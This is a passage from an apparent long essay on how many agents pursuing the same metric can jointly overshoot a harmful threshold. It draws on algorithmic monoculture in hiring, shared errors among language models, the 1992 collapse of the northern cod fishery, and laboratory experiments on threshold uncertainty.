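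If an algorithm is exactly as accurate as a human evaluator and one firm uses it, the other firm does better with an independent human evaluator, who may pick out somebody the algorithm undervalued. As the algorithm gradually improves, its extra accuracy eventually just makes up for the lost independence, and a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does equally well with either method. After a slight further improvement, the algorithm is the better choice for both firms. But each firm now faces a stronger rival than it did when both relied on human evaluators, and it has gained almost nothing in exchange.

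In an invented example, three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. The rankings follow the Mallows model, a standard model in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by a fixed factor. The factor is 0.5 for the human evaluators, who put the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time, and 0.46 for the algorithm, which does so 60 per cent of the time. Both firms prefer the algorithm, but when both use it, their two hires are worth 2.47 in total on average, compared with 2.48 when both use human evaluators.

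The loss is under half a per cent and occurs only when the algorithm's accuracy falls within a narrow range. If the algorithm puts the best candidate first less than 59.3 per cent of the time, at least one firm has reason to keep its own evaluator. Above about 60.5 per cent, both firms gain from the algorithm.

The losses that Kleinberg and Raghavan report are also small, about 4 per cent in an example with two firms and a fall from 0.552 to 0.551 per firm in one with three. The losses can be much larger if a bad hire costs a firm more than the work is worth, because the combined value can then turn from positive to negative. But sharing a ranking makes no difference under another standard model, Plackett–Luce. In a case with 15 candidates where very large errors are more common, sharing one even helps the firm that hires second.

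Each firm in this theorem wants the best hire for itself, so the firms do not share a goal. If both firms in the invented example cared only about the combined value, one would use the algorithm and the other its own evaluator. Their hires would be worth 2.51 in total, more than if both used the same kind of method. The theorem therefore supports Manheim's remark only indirectly. It applies to agents with a common goal if they all adopt the best tool without noticing that they are giving up independent judgement.

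There is evidence that AI systems already lack much of this independence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random choice. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random choice. Pairs of more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. Copies of a single model are likely to share even more.

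These comparisons assume that every wrong answer is equally likely. But some questions have a misleading answer that many models would choose even if their developers had nothing in common. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions one compares.

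Kim and colleagues also had language models rank real résumés in a simulated job market. Firms got the weakest results when they all used the same model, which fits the theory. But they did best with the latest models from different companies, rather than with models chosen at random. The latest models shared more errors, but their greater accuracy more than made up for the reduced variety. The test was small, used models from 2024, and judged results against human ratings of 30 applicants for 15 jobs.

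Raghavan has since argued, with the philosopher Brian Hedden, that the case against monoculture is weaker than critics suppose (*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, 2026). Human evaluators also share some mistakes, such as overrating attractive applicants, so replacing the algorithm would not give firms fully independent opinions. Firms can also choose their methods, and they gain from finding good candidates whom everyone else has missed. Hedden and Raghavan cite a proof that, in a market like this, the best possible result is at most twice as good as the one that self-interested firms reach. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also derives a limit on the loss in a hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare.

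A limit of two still allows half the value to be lost, though Hedden and Raghavan expect much smaller losses outside unusual cases. More importantly for group overoptimisation, the value of the hires in these markets simply adds up, and nothing turns harmful once a total passes a threshold. Applying the same limits to a system with an extremal region would therefore be unsafe.

Hedden and Raghavan also point out that a shared method can draw on more than one opinion. They simulated a market with 1,000 candidates in which firms used one shared estimate of each candidate, separate estimates, or a shared average of all the separate estimates. The shared average gave the best hires, separate estimates were close behind, and the single shared estimate did worst. Building such an average may be expensive, because somebody has to collect all the information behind it.

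### What the agents need to know about one another

The strongest objection to Manheim's remark is that agents who share a goal, know that they share it and can see one another's actions should be able to avoid the failure. The combination of actions that serves the goal best is an equilibrium, meaning that no agent can do better by changing only its own action. Any change that was better for one agent would be better for all of them, and no better combination exists. The herders' best outcome is not an equilibrium, since each herder gains by adding another cow. Shared goals remove this motive to free-ride, which means taking a benefit and leaving the harm to others.

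The objection holds in the example of the five agents who each supply 5. If they act in turn and can see the total, the first supplies 5 and the rest see that nothing more is needed, so they don't have to know how many agents there are. If they have to act at the same time, they need only know that there are five of them and expect an equal split.

However, there can be more than one equilibrium. Suppose a seventh teacher joins the six from the school. If one of the seven then stops, parents still receive 12 messages a week and go on ignoring most of them. No teacher can improve matters by stopping alone, even if all seven want the same thing and know exactly what is happening. Manheim likewise notes that agents can find it hard to escape a bad equilibrium even when they share goals.

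So aligned goals are most dangerous when agents can see neither the running total nor how many others are adding to it. Agents in Model 1.2 lack this information because each sees only its own variable. Learning more about the threshold does not make up for the missing information and can even do harm. Suppose the threshold is 10. Two agents who know only that it lies between 0 and 20, and who each believe they are alone, supply 5 each and happen to reach the best possible result. If both learn that the threshold is exactly 10 but still believe they are alone, each supplies 10, so the total is 20 and the goal's value is −20.

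Agents that can see the total can still cross the threshold if they have to judge for themselves where it lies. Suppose five agents watch the total and keep adding small amounts until it is one unit short of where they think the threshold is. Their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The agent with the highest estimate stops last, so the group crosses the threshold 58 per cent of the time, just as in the unilateralist's curse. If all five use the same single estimate, they cross it 16 per cent of the time. A shared method is safer here than separate judgements because no agent has a higher estimate that leads it to continue after the others stop. If the agents average their five estimates and all stop one unit short of the average, the risk drops to about 1 per cent.

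## The collapse of the northern cod fishery

In the 1980s, the Canadian government set a yearly quota for northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador, and the fleets' catches were public, so everybody could see the total caught so far. But government scientists greatly overestimated how many cod were left, partly because trawlers kept finding them so easily. The stock collapsed in the early 1990s, and the government announced a two-year fishing ban that stayed in force until 2024.

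### From the peak to the ban

For a century before 1950, boats caught about 250,000 tonnes of northern cod a year without any obvious effect on the stock, according to Emery's *The Northern Cod Crisis* (1992), a background paper for the Canadian Parliament. Then powerful trawlers, many of them European, began to fish the deep water where cod gather to spawn. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) puts the peak catch at 810,000 tonnes, in 1968. Between 1962 and 1977, the weight of cod available to catch fell by 82 per cent, according to Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *Cod Moratorium*.

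International quotas came in during the 1970s but were too high to limit catches. In 1974, the quota was 657,000 tonnes and the fleets caught only 372,000. On 1 January 1977, Canada took control of the waters within 200 nautical miles of its coast, and Canadian boats replaced most of the foreign ones. The stock began to grow again. In the 1980s, Canada aimed to catch about 16 per cent of the exploitable stock each year. Companies borrowed heavily to pay for boats and processing plants, and in 1982 a government task force predicted that the Canadian quota would reach 400,000 tonnes by 1987.

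It never rose above 266,000. Emery gives these figures, in thousands of tonnes:

| Year | Quota | Inshore catch | Offshore catch | Total catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 135 | 81 | 57 | 138 |
| 1982 | 230 | 113 | 117 | 230 |
| 1986 | 266 | 72 | 179 | 251 |
| 1988 | 266 | 101 | 168 | 269 |
| 1990 | 199 | 113 | 106 | 219 |
| 1991 | 190 | 60 | 90 | 150 |

The inshore boats worked near the coast with traps, nets and lines, while trawlers took most of the offshore catch. In January 1989, government scientists reported that the stock was much smaller than they had believed and that meeting the target required cutting the quota to 125,000 tonnes. The fisheries minister set it at 235,000 tonnes to limit job losses, then lowered it again in each of the next three years.

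By 1992, the spawning biomass (the total weight of cod old enough to breed) was between 72,000 and 110,000 tonnes. It had been about 400,000 tonnes four years earlier and 1.6 million in the early 1960s. The government announced the ban on 2 July 1992, along with emergency payments for about 19,000 fishers and plant workers.

### How much fishing a stock can bear

In the simplest standard model, a stock of fish grows logistically:

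growth per year = rB(1 − B/K)

B is the biomass, or total weight of the stock. K is the capacity, the largest stock that the environment can support, and r is the growth rate when fish are few and food is plentiful. The stock adds little biomass when it is small, because there are few fish to breed, or when it is near capacity, because the fish compete for food. Growth is greatest at half of capacity, where it equals rK/4. This amount is the maximum sustainable yield, the largest harvest that the stock can replace indefinitely.

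If K is 1,000 and r is 0.4, the maximum sustainable yield is 100. Ten fleets that take 9 each remove 90 a year. Starting from capacity, the stock shrinks to about 658, where its growth is also 90, and stays there. But if the ten fleets take 11 each, they remove 110, more than the stock can replace at any size, so it eventually falls to zero. One fleet taking 11 on its own would leave the stock at 972.

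The fall to zero takes 40 years and looks mild for much of that time. The last column below shows how many fleets would have to stop fishing permanently to save the stock if the others carried on as before.

| Year | Stock | Fleets that must stop |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 600 | 1 |
| 20 | 487 | 1 |
| 30 | 367 | 2 |
| 35 | 257 | 4 |
| 39 | 69 | 8 |

In Model 1.1, the number of agents who must withdraw depends only on how far the total exceeds the threshold. In the cod fishery, it also depends on how long they wait, because a smaller stock replaces less of what they take.

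The Gordon–Schaefer model addresses why the fleets would fish so hard, which logistic growth does not explain. It combines the 1950s work of the economist H. Scott Gordon and the biologist Milner Schaefer, and assumes that the catch is proportional to both the fishing effort and the stock. Suppose each boat catches 1 per cent of the stock in a year and costs 2 to run, and each unit of fish sells for 1. With E boats, the stock settles at 1,000(1 − E/40).

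A single owner would make the largest profit with 16 boats. The stock would settle at 600 and the catch at 96, leaving a profit of 64 after costs of 32. Under open access, where anyone may fish, boats keep joining until no profit is left, which happens at 32 boats, twice the single owner's number. The stock is then 200, and the catch is 64, a third less than the single owner's and only just enough to cover the costs.

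This is the tragedy of the commons, but the model also includes a check on overfishing. As the stock falls from 1,000 to 200, each boat's catch falls from 10 to 2, so owners can see how few fish remain and have a reason to stay away. This check depends on catches falling in step with the stock.

### Why trawlers kept finding cod

Fisheries scientists measure fishing success as catch per unit of effort, for example the tonnes of fish that a trawler takes in an hour. They use the term *hyperstability* when catch per unit of effort stays high while the stock declines. This can happen when the remaining fish crowd together and skippers know where to look. Boats spend little time in empty water, so their catch rate depends on how dense the best patches are and very little on how many patches have disappeared. *The illusion of plenty*, by Erisman, Allen and colleagues, tested for hyperstability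 in two species of bass off southern California, where fishers target the gatherings at which the fish spawn.

Suppose the catch rate varies as the stock to the power 0.3. If the stock falls by 90 per cent, the catch rate only halves, because 0.1 to the power 0.3 is 0.50. If the stock in the earlier example has fallen from 1,000 to 100, a regulator who assumes that the catch rate is proportional to the stock will estimate the stock at 500. A seemingly cautious quota of 20 per cent would then be 100, the entire remaining stock. Falling catch rates would also do almost nothing to limit fishing under open access, because boats that used to stop making money at a stock of 200 could now cover their costs until it fell below 5.

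Northern cod crowded together in this way. Jeffrey Hutchings's *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod* (1996) used research surveys, which also tow nets where skippers would not bother to fish. Between 1981 and 1992, the share of tows that caught less than 100 kilograms rose from 76 to 97 per cent, and the share that caught between 100 and 500 kilograms fell from 22 to 2 per cent. But the share that caught more than 500 kilograms stayed at about 1.5 per cent until 1992, then fell to zero. A skipper who could find the dense patches would have noticed little change until they were gone.

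The cod also moved. Rose, deYoung and colleagues (2000), in *Distribution shifts and overfishing the northern cod (Gadus morhua)*, found that about 450,000 tonnes of cod appeared in the south of their range in the early 1990s, at four times the densities of the 1980s, while numbers fell in the north. Every index of abundance in the south rose, including those from research surveys, although the stock as a whole was shrinking, so even an independent survey would have misled anyone who looked only there.

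Inshore fishers, by contrast, used traps and gillnets, which stay in one place and catch what comes past. *Temporal changes in harvesting dynamics of Canadian inshore fisheries* (Hutchings and Ferguson, 2000) found that these fishers reported falls in catch rates of 40 per cent for traps and 75 per cent for gillnets between 1980 and 1991. The true deterioration was probably worse, since the fishers also increased their effort, used smaller meshes and larger traps, and left their gear in the water for longer. Still, inshore catches were an ambiguous signal, because they depend on how many cod migrate to the coast each summer and had failed in some places before without any general decline.

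### How the scientists overestimated the stock

The government commissioned a review after the shock of 1989. Harris (1990), in *Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock*, traced much of the error to the trawlers' catch rates. Scientists reconstructed the stock from past catches, but for the most recent years they also needed research surveys and the catch per unit of effort of large trawlers to judge whether it was growing.

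Until 1977, most of the catch-rate data came from foreign vessels. From 1978 they came from Canadian ones, and only two years of data covered both. The Canadian fleet became much more efficient between 1980 and 1985, as crews gained experience and equipment improved. Scientists took the better catches as evidence of more fish.

A growing stock made the fishing look lighter than it was. Harris illustrated this with a catch of 150,000 tonnes. If scientists believe this is 25 per cent of the stock, they will estimate the stock at 600,000 tonnes, but if they believe it is 15 per cent, they will estimate a million. Harris concluded that the real rate of fishing since 1977 had been at least double the target. By 1988, fishing was removing roughly a third of the exploitable fish each year.

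The result also depended on which years the scientists included. When the panel used the trawlers' catch rates from 1978 onwards, it estimated fishing mortality (the rate at which fishing kills fish) at 0.34 for 1988. Leaving out the years before 1985 raised the estimate to 0.57. The official estimate was about 0.45.

Other data besides catch rates also had problems. The 1986 research survey was misleading, probably because it was done at a different time of year. The panel also thought that boats might be discarding or failing to report more than 30,000 tonnes of cod, which the calculations left out. The later paper *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse* treats the role of catch rates as a hypothesis that still needed testing, since researchers had not checked every supposed lesson of the collapse against the data.

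An association of inshore fishers commissioned a report in 1986 or 1987 that suggested the government was overestimating the stock by more than 100 per cent, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Cod Moratorium of 1992*. The association also went to court. Harris thought officials might have heeded such warnings if they had been less committed to the belief that their strategy was working.

Yet the panel did not foresee the collapse either. It called for deep cuts in fishing, but it saw no immediate threat to the stock's survival and thought nothing drastic had happened to the total biomass yet. U.S. GLOBEC's *Northern Cod*, which uses data up to 1990, predicted that the stock would grow again if quotas stayed near 200,000 tonnes.

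### Overfishing or a colder ocean

Few people dispute that overfishing caused the decline of the 1960s and 1970s. The dispute is over the decline of the early 1990s, when the water off Newfoundland was unusually cold and the stock of capelin, a small fish that cod eat, collapsed. The *Report on the Status of Groundfish Stocks in the Canadian Northwest Atlantic* found that several northern cod populations had declined together, while populations further south followed a different pattern. The shared decline could have had a common environmental cause, though many of the same fishing policies also applied across the region.

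The most striking evidence for an environmental cause comes from the department's current model, which estimates that natural mortality, the rate of death from causes other than fishing, rose from below 0.4 to a peak of 2.5 around 1992–94. At a rate of 2.5, more than nine in ten adult cod would die within a year even without fishing. But this is an estimate, and such a model can count fishing deaths as natural ones, or the reverse, especially when boats underreport their catches.

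Hutchings and his colleague Ransom Myers argued in 1994 that overfishing had caused the collapse, and Hutchings's 1996 review called overfishing the only significant cause. *Why do fish stocks collapse?*, by Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman, extended the argument to six Canadian cod populations. The three researchers found no sign that unusually few young fish had joined the populations before the collapse, and calculated that they would almost certainly have detected a 20 per cent fall in the number joining. This is evidence against a failure of reproduction, but it does not rule out that older cod starved or froze.

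Rose and colleagues attributed the shift south to climate, changes in the capelin and the accumulated effects of fishing on how cod behave, and argued that the shift then exposed the cod to more fishing. Rose later put more of the blame on the fleets. In 2019, he and Carl Walters argued that the department had underestimated overfishing and overestimated natural causes, according to The Independent's *Who Took the Fish from the Goddamn Water?*

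The logistic model shows how the two causes can combine. Ten fleets can safely take 9 each, or 90 in total, when r is 0.4 and the maximum sustainable yield is 100. If colder water lowers r to 0.32, the maximum sustainable yield falls to 80, and the same catch wipes out the stock. A stock already reduced by heavy fishing would have been less able to survive such a change. Fishing therefore seems likely to have made the collapse possible, but how much the ocean contributed in the final years remains uncertain.

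### How far ignorance explains it

The fleets meet the condition that no agent could cross the threshold alone. In *Five centuries of cod catches in Eastern Canada*, Schijns, Froese and colleagues modelled the stock from historical catches. According to Hakai Magazine's *Want to Save a Failing Fishery?*, their model suggests that careful management after 1977 could have sustained catches of around 200,000 tonnes a year. In every year that Emery lists between 1982 and 1990, the inshore and offshore catches were each below this figure but together exceeded it by between a tenth and a third.

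So the combined influence crossed the threshold, although 200,000 tonnes is a rough estimate of that threshold. It assumes that Canada would first have let the stock rebuild, and the safe catch was probably lower if the environment was getting worse.

The metrics also failed, at least for the trawlers and the regulator. High catch rates had once meant plentiful cod, but from 1980 they increasingly reflected better boats and denser shoals. The inshore fishers' own catches showed signs of trouble, so the condition that the metrics fail holds only partly for them.

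The fleets therefore meet the three conditions, but the regulator fits them less well. Canada allowed the whole excess in a single decision when it set the quota at 266,000 tonnes. In that respect, the collapse looks more like one agent pushing a flawed metric too far, as in the experiment by Gao and colleagues.

Ignorance explains more of the overfishing before 1989 than after it. Emery notes that Canada's catch never exceeded the total quota, whereas fleets that were simply racing one another for fish would be expected to break their limits. Most of the overfishing was legal, and the people who allowed it thought it met a cautious target.

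The new advice in 1989 was a partial test of how people would act on better information. The scientists wanted to cut the quota by about half, but the minister cut it by 12 per cent. He had thousands of jobs to consider and still hoped to keep the stock near its current size, so his decision reflected a conflict between goals as well as a mistake about the fish. Gradual cuts were also official policy elsewhere in Atlantic Canada, where a rule for closing the gap to the target in steps failed too.

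Outside the 200-mile limit, countries competed openly for the cod. Only about 3 to 5 per cent of the stock was there on average, but Canada estimated that foreign boats caught 48,900 tonnes in 1991. Most of the boats belonged to the European Community, which rejected an international ban on fishing there because Canada was fishing the same stock inside its zone. Better stock estimates alone would not have ended that dispute. Harris's panel was frustrated enough to suggest that Canada seriously consider fishing there too, to make it less profitable for the Europeans.

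### Fishers who made their own rules

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases in which the users of a common-pool resource had managed it themselves, some of them for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule dating from 1517 allowed each family to send only as many cows to the summer pasture as it could feed through the winter. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she compared successes with failures and found that lasting arrangements tended to share eight features:

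- It is clear who may use the resource and where its boundaries lie.
- The rules suit local conditions, and people who benefit more also contribute more.
- Most people who live under the rules can help to change them.
- Monitors watch both the resource and its users, and answer to the users or are users themselves.
- Penalties start small and grow with repeated or serious offences.
- Users have a cheap and quick way to settle disputes.
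- The government accepts the users' right to organise.
- In large systems, small groups manage local matters within larger organisations.

One of her fisheries was at Alanya in Turkey, where about a hundred fishers had been fighting over the best spots. In the 1970s, after years of trial and error, they listed all the good locations and spaced them so that one net would not block the next. Each September, the fishers draw lots for a starting place. They then move one place east every day until January, and one place west every day until May, so that everyone gets a turn at the best spots. Enforcement takes almost no effort, because a fisher who finds somebody else in the day's allotted place will object at once.

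The scheme ended the fighting, though Ostrom rated it fragile. It also avoids the problem that defeated the scientists in Newfoundland, because the rules at Alanya fix who fishes where, and nobody needs to know how many fish there are to follow or enforce them. But the rules do not directly limit the total catch, so they might not save an overfished stock. Closing part of the fishing grounds would protect the fish in the closed area without an accurate count, as long as they stay there.

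The northern cod fishery lacked several of the features Ostrom described. The stock crossed the boundary of Canada's zone, inshore fishers had little say over the quota, and governments could not agree on penalties for foreign boats. Monitoring was extensive, but much of it measured how well trawlers found fish. Ostrom's work shows that users can govern a commons, and in her cases they tended to do better when they could observe the state of the resource.

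### The stock since 1992

The ban lasted beyond its two-year term because the cod stayed scarce. Spawning biomass reached its lowest level in 1995 and grew noticeably only between 2010 and 2016. Limited inshore fishing continued in most years.

The commercial fishery reopened in 2024, after the department changed how it assesses the stock and lowered the threshold below which it considers the stock to be in the "critical zone". The threshold had been the average spawning biomass of the 1980s. After a review in 2023, it became 40 per cent of the spawning biomass that would produce the maximum sustainable yield. The stock was above the new threshold, and the department authorised a total catch of 21,317 tonnes for the first season and 42,867 for the second.

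The department's latest estimates of spawning biomass are 449,000 tonnes at the start of 2025, or 1.9 times the threshold, and 542,000 tonnes at the start of 2026, or 2.3 times. The 2026 estimate is in the "healthy zone", which begins at twice the threshold, though the probability that the stock was in that zone is only 70 per cent. The fishers' union, FFAW-Unifor (2026), welcomed the result as confirmation of what its members had been seeing at sea. Oceana Canada's *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn’t Mean Recovery* (2026) objected that the word "healthy" overstates the progress.

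The department's own report gives the objection some support. Its estimate of the biomass needed for the maximum sustainable yield has fallen as the cod's growth and survival have changed. The threshold has fallen with it, so the stock's status has improved more than the increase in fish alone would justify. The 2026 spawning biomass is about a third of the 1.6 million tonnes that Emery gives for the early 1960s, although the two figures come from different methods.

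The data are still inconsistent. Fishers have been returning fewer tags from marked cod than expected from the rising catch. The department could not explain this, so it left out tagging data from 2020 onwards to stop its estimates from shifting with each assessment.

In June 2026, the government raised the main quota from 38,000 to 59,000 tonnes (ECO Magazine, *Northern Cod Enters Healthy Zone for First Time Since 1992 Moratorium*, 2026). If catches outside that quota stay about the same, total removals will be close to 64,000 tonnes. For a catch of that size, the department's projections give a 44 per cent chance that the stock will be smaller in 2029 than in 2026 and a 5 per cent chance that it will be back in the critical zone.

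## Laboratory groups facing a threshold they cannot locate

Experimenters can use students and small sums of money to test whether groups are more likely to stop in time when they know where a threshold is. They set the payoffs, so they know that everyone loses if the group crosses the threshold, and they can tell one group where it is and leave another to guess. Nobody can rerun the cod fishery with an accurate estimate of the stock to make the same comparison.

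In many of these games, players have to pay money in to stay safe, whereas fishing fleets have to catch less. The incentives are much the same, because a player who keeps money and a boat that takes more fish both gain privately while adding to everyone's risk.

### A known target without discussion

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, every player paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had not paid in. If it fell short, they risked losing all their remaining money, with a probability they knew from the start.

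Five of ten groups reached the target when the probability of loss was 90 per cent, one of ten when it was 50 per cent, and none of ten when it was 10 per cent.

The failures at the two lower risks were not necessarily mistakes. A player who pays a fair share of €20 keeps €20 if the group succeeds. If nobody pays anything, each player keeps €4 on average at a risk of 90 per cent, €20 at 50 per cent and €36 at 10 per cent. So the target was clearly worth reaching only at the highest risk, and even then half the groups missed it.

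In *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*, Milinski and Innocenti report a larger version from 2023, with 90 groups at the University of Nottingham, pounds instead of euros, and a 90 per cent risk throughout. In 60 of the groups, players also lost money if the fund was behind schedule after rounds 2, 4, 6 or 8. Staying on schedule cost nothing extra, since the payments counted towards the final target. Yet only 21 of the 60 groups avoided all these losses, and the 60 reached the final target about as often as the other 30.

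Milinski and Innocenti explain this by lasting differences between players. About 35 per cent paid less than the fair share of £20, and players' first-round payments were a good guide to their totals. The other players often made up the shortfall, but rarely when four or five of the six paid too little. In one such group that still succeeded, two players paid £40 and £28. Milinski and Innocenti call the low payers "extortioners", which implies more intent than their measure can show, because even someone who paid £18 counts as one.

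### Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) divided 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into 40 groups of ten. They let the players communicate before playing and varied what the players knew.

Each player had €11 and could buy up to 20 chips, the first ten for €0.10 each and the next ten for €1 each. Each chip bought paid every member of the group €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost money, €15 in the basic version. Each player also had a separate €20, so that nobody went home in debt.

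Before buying, each player proposed a total for the group and pledged a number of chips. Everyone saw the proposals and pledges, which were not binding. The players then bought their chips simultaneously, and only once. They had already played five practice rounds with other partners. The instructions did not mention the climate.

Ten groups played each of four versions:

| Threshold, in chips | Loss per player | Average total bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
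|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Where the table gives a range, a computerised spinning wheel picked the threshold after the players had paid, with every value in the range equally likely. Of the 20 groups with an unknown threshold, 16 bought so few chips that they were certain to lose. The other four reduced their risk of losing to between 80 and 93 per cent, and all four lost. Two groups with a known threshold failed, and in each of them one player had bought far fewer chips than promised.

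Of the players who knew the threshold, 98 per cent bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. Players who did not know it proposed higher totals, about 166 on average, but roughly four in five bought fewer chips than they had pledged. In a questionnaire afterwards, many of these players said they had used their proposals and pledges to get others to contribute.

### Why the size of the loss matters less

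Suppose the threshold is 150 and nine players buy 15 chips each, for a total of 135. If the tenth player also buys 15, the group avoids the loss and the tenth player ends with €12.50. If the tenth player buys nothing, they save €5.25 but trigger the loss of €15, and so end with €2.75. Even if the loss turns out to be only €10, they end with €7.75, which is still less than €12.50. Not knowing the size of the loss therefore gives no player a reason to buy fewer chips.

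Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, and nine players buy all 20 of their chips. If the tenth does too, the total is 200, the group is certainly safe, and everyone ends with €10. If the tenth player skips the ten expensive chips instead, this saves €10, gives up €0.50 in payments, and creates a 10 per cent chance of losing €15, which costs €1.50 on average. The player therefore expects to end with €18 instead of €10. The other nine lose €2 each on average, or €18 in all, so the group is €10 worse off.

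If all ten players skip the expensive chips, they buy only 100 chips between them, the loss is certain, and each ends with nothing beyond the separate €20. A selfish player would then not buy even the cheap chips, since each costs €0.10, returns €0.05 to the buyer and no longer affects the risk. The only equilibrium is for everyone to buy nothing. Real players were more generous. With an unknown threshold and a fixed loss, 30 per cent bought nothing, but 36 per cent bought exactly the ten cheap chips.

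If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range R chips wide, each extra chip within that range lowers the risk of loss by 1/R, which is worth €15/R to the buyer. An expensive chip costs the buyer €0.95, after subtracting the €0.05 it pays back. So a player whose partners are doing their share gains by buying one only if R is less than 15 ÷ 0.95, or about 15.8.

### How good an estimate has to be

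In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this rule with 30 new groups and three narrower ranges. The loss was €15 throughout. The first and last rows below come from the earlier experiment.

| Threshold | Chips needed to be safe | Average total bought | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledge |
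|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150 | 151 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 155 | 154 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 160 | 117 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 165 | 113 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 200 | 77 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation broke down between the second and third rows, where the rule predicts it would. With a threshold range of 145 to 155, the six groups that did not make themselves completely safe had a 30 to 80 per cent chance of avoiding the loss. With a range of 140 to 160, no group bought even 140 chips.

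Better science may not be enough to prevent such failures. Narrowing the range from 100 to 200 down to 140 to 160 removed four-fifths of the uncertainty and raised the average total by about half, but every group still failed. The dividing line depends on the payoffs. If the loss were €50 instead of €15, the same formula would put the line at a width of about 53 chips, and a range of 135 to 165 would be narrow enough.

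Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that fear of a threshold is a weak basis for a treaty when nobody knows where the threshold is. They recommend adding penalties that each country can be sure of. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, did this by restricting trade with countries that stayed outside it.

### Requests from a pool of unknown size

In an older series of experiments, players took from a common pool. Budescu, Rapoport and Suleiman (1990), in *Resource dilemmas with environmental uncertainty and asymmetric players*, had the members of each group privately request points in 30 trials. If the requests totalled no more than the pool, all players received what they had requested. Otherwise they all received nothing. In groups of five, the pool was either exactly 500 points, somewhere from 250 to 750, or somewhere from 0 to 1,000. The average pool size was always 500, but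 players requested more as the range widened.

This could be a misjudgement. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) lists several explanations from earlier research, including optimism, self-serving bias, and a tendency to assume that a more variable quantity is also larger on average.

But self-interest can produce the same pattern without any misjudgement. Suppose the pool is equally likely to be any size from L to H, a player requests r, and the other four request S in total. If the five requests add up to an amount between L and H, the player is paid with probability (H − S − r)/(H − L), and the request with the highest expected payment is (H − S)/2. If all five players care only about their average winnings and reason this way, each requests H/6. The table compares the results with an equal split when the size of the pool is known.

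| Pool | Request per player | Total requested | Chance of being paid | Average payment per player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100 | 500 | 100% | 100 |
| 250 to 750 | 125 | 625 | 25% | 31 |
| 0 to 1,000 | 167 | 833 | 17% | 28 |

Players who wanted to maximise the group's winnings would request 75 each in the second case, for an average payment of 56, and 100 each in the third, for an average payment of 50. They would not request more than 100 even if the uncertainty were greater.

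A little uncertainty can make selfish players more careful. If the pool is between 465 and 535 and the others keep the total at 465, no player gains by risking the whole payment for a few extra points. Each then requests 93, less than when the pool is known to be 500.

*Equilibrium solutions for resource dilemmas* derives the equilibrium for this class of games and finds that it accounts for the main experimental pattern. Two further experiments by Budescu, Rapoport and Suleiman, reported in *Common pool resource dilemmas under uncertainty* (1995), supported the theory's broad predictions. Barrett and Dannenberg note in their review of this research that uncertainty had a significant effect only when the range became much wider, which fits the calculation.

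Bias and self-interest both predict larger requests when uncertainty is high, so this doesn't prove that the players were free of bias. Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments provide better evidence, because they asked players to guess the threshold and the average guess was close to the true average of 150. Those groups failed even though their members had a reasonable idea of the risk.

In the games described so far where players take from a pool, each player decides only once. Botelho, Dinar and colleagues studied a resource that players used over several periods, and groups sustained it for longer when there was less uncertainty about it.

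### When a threshold makes groups more careful

One experiment at Stockholm University seems to support the opposite conclusion. Its 41 groups, usually of four students, each harvested from a stock that started at 50 units and could grow by up to nine units per round. In 21 groups, growth slowed gradually as the stock became small. In the other 20, players triggered a regime change if their harvests took the stock below 20 units. Growth then fell abruptly from seven units to one, and did not recover until the stock was back at 25.

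The groups that faced the threshold overharvested less and earned a larger share of the maximum possible earnings. This was true even among groups that made agreements and kept them. Those with the threshold earned about 86 per cent of the maximum, and those without it about 67 per cent. Groups with the threshold missed out on earnings mostly by harvesting too little.

The experimenters' explanation is that danger made people talk more effectively, which helped them agree. Players in the threshold groups did rate their discussions more highly, but they did so after the game, so a good result may have improved their opinion. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* offers some independent support. Communication also improved outcomes in that experiment, although it did not change the behaviour of committed free riders.

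Differences in design explain most of the apparent contradiction. Students in Stockholm knew that growth would collapse below 20 units. They learned the size of the stock after every round and could talk face to face at any time. They could also correct a mistake, because crossing the threshold slowed growth but did not immediately destroy the stock. Barrett and Dannenberg's players in the unknown-threshold versions had one chance to buy chips and could not find out when they had bought enough.

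The Stockholm experiment compared a known threshold with none, while Barrett and Dannenberg compared known thresholds with unknown ones. A summary of this research in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reconciles the two. Groups cooperate best when they know where the threshold is, less well when they know only that there is one, and worst when there is none.

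### What carries over to group overoptimisation

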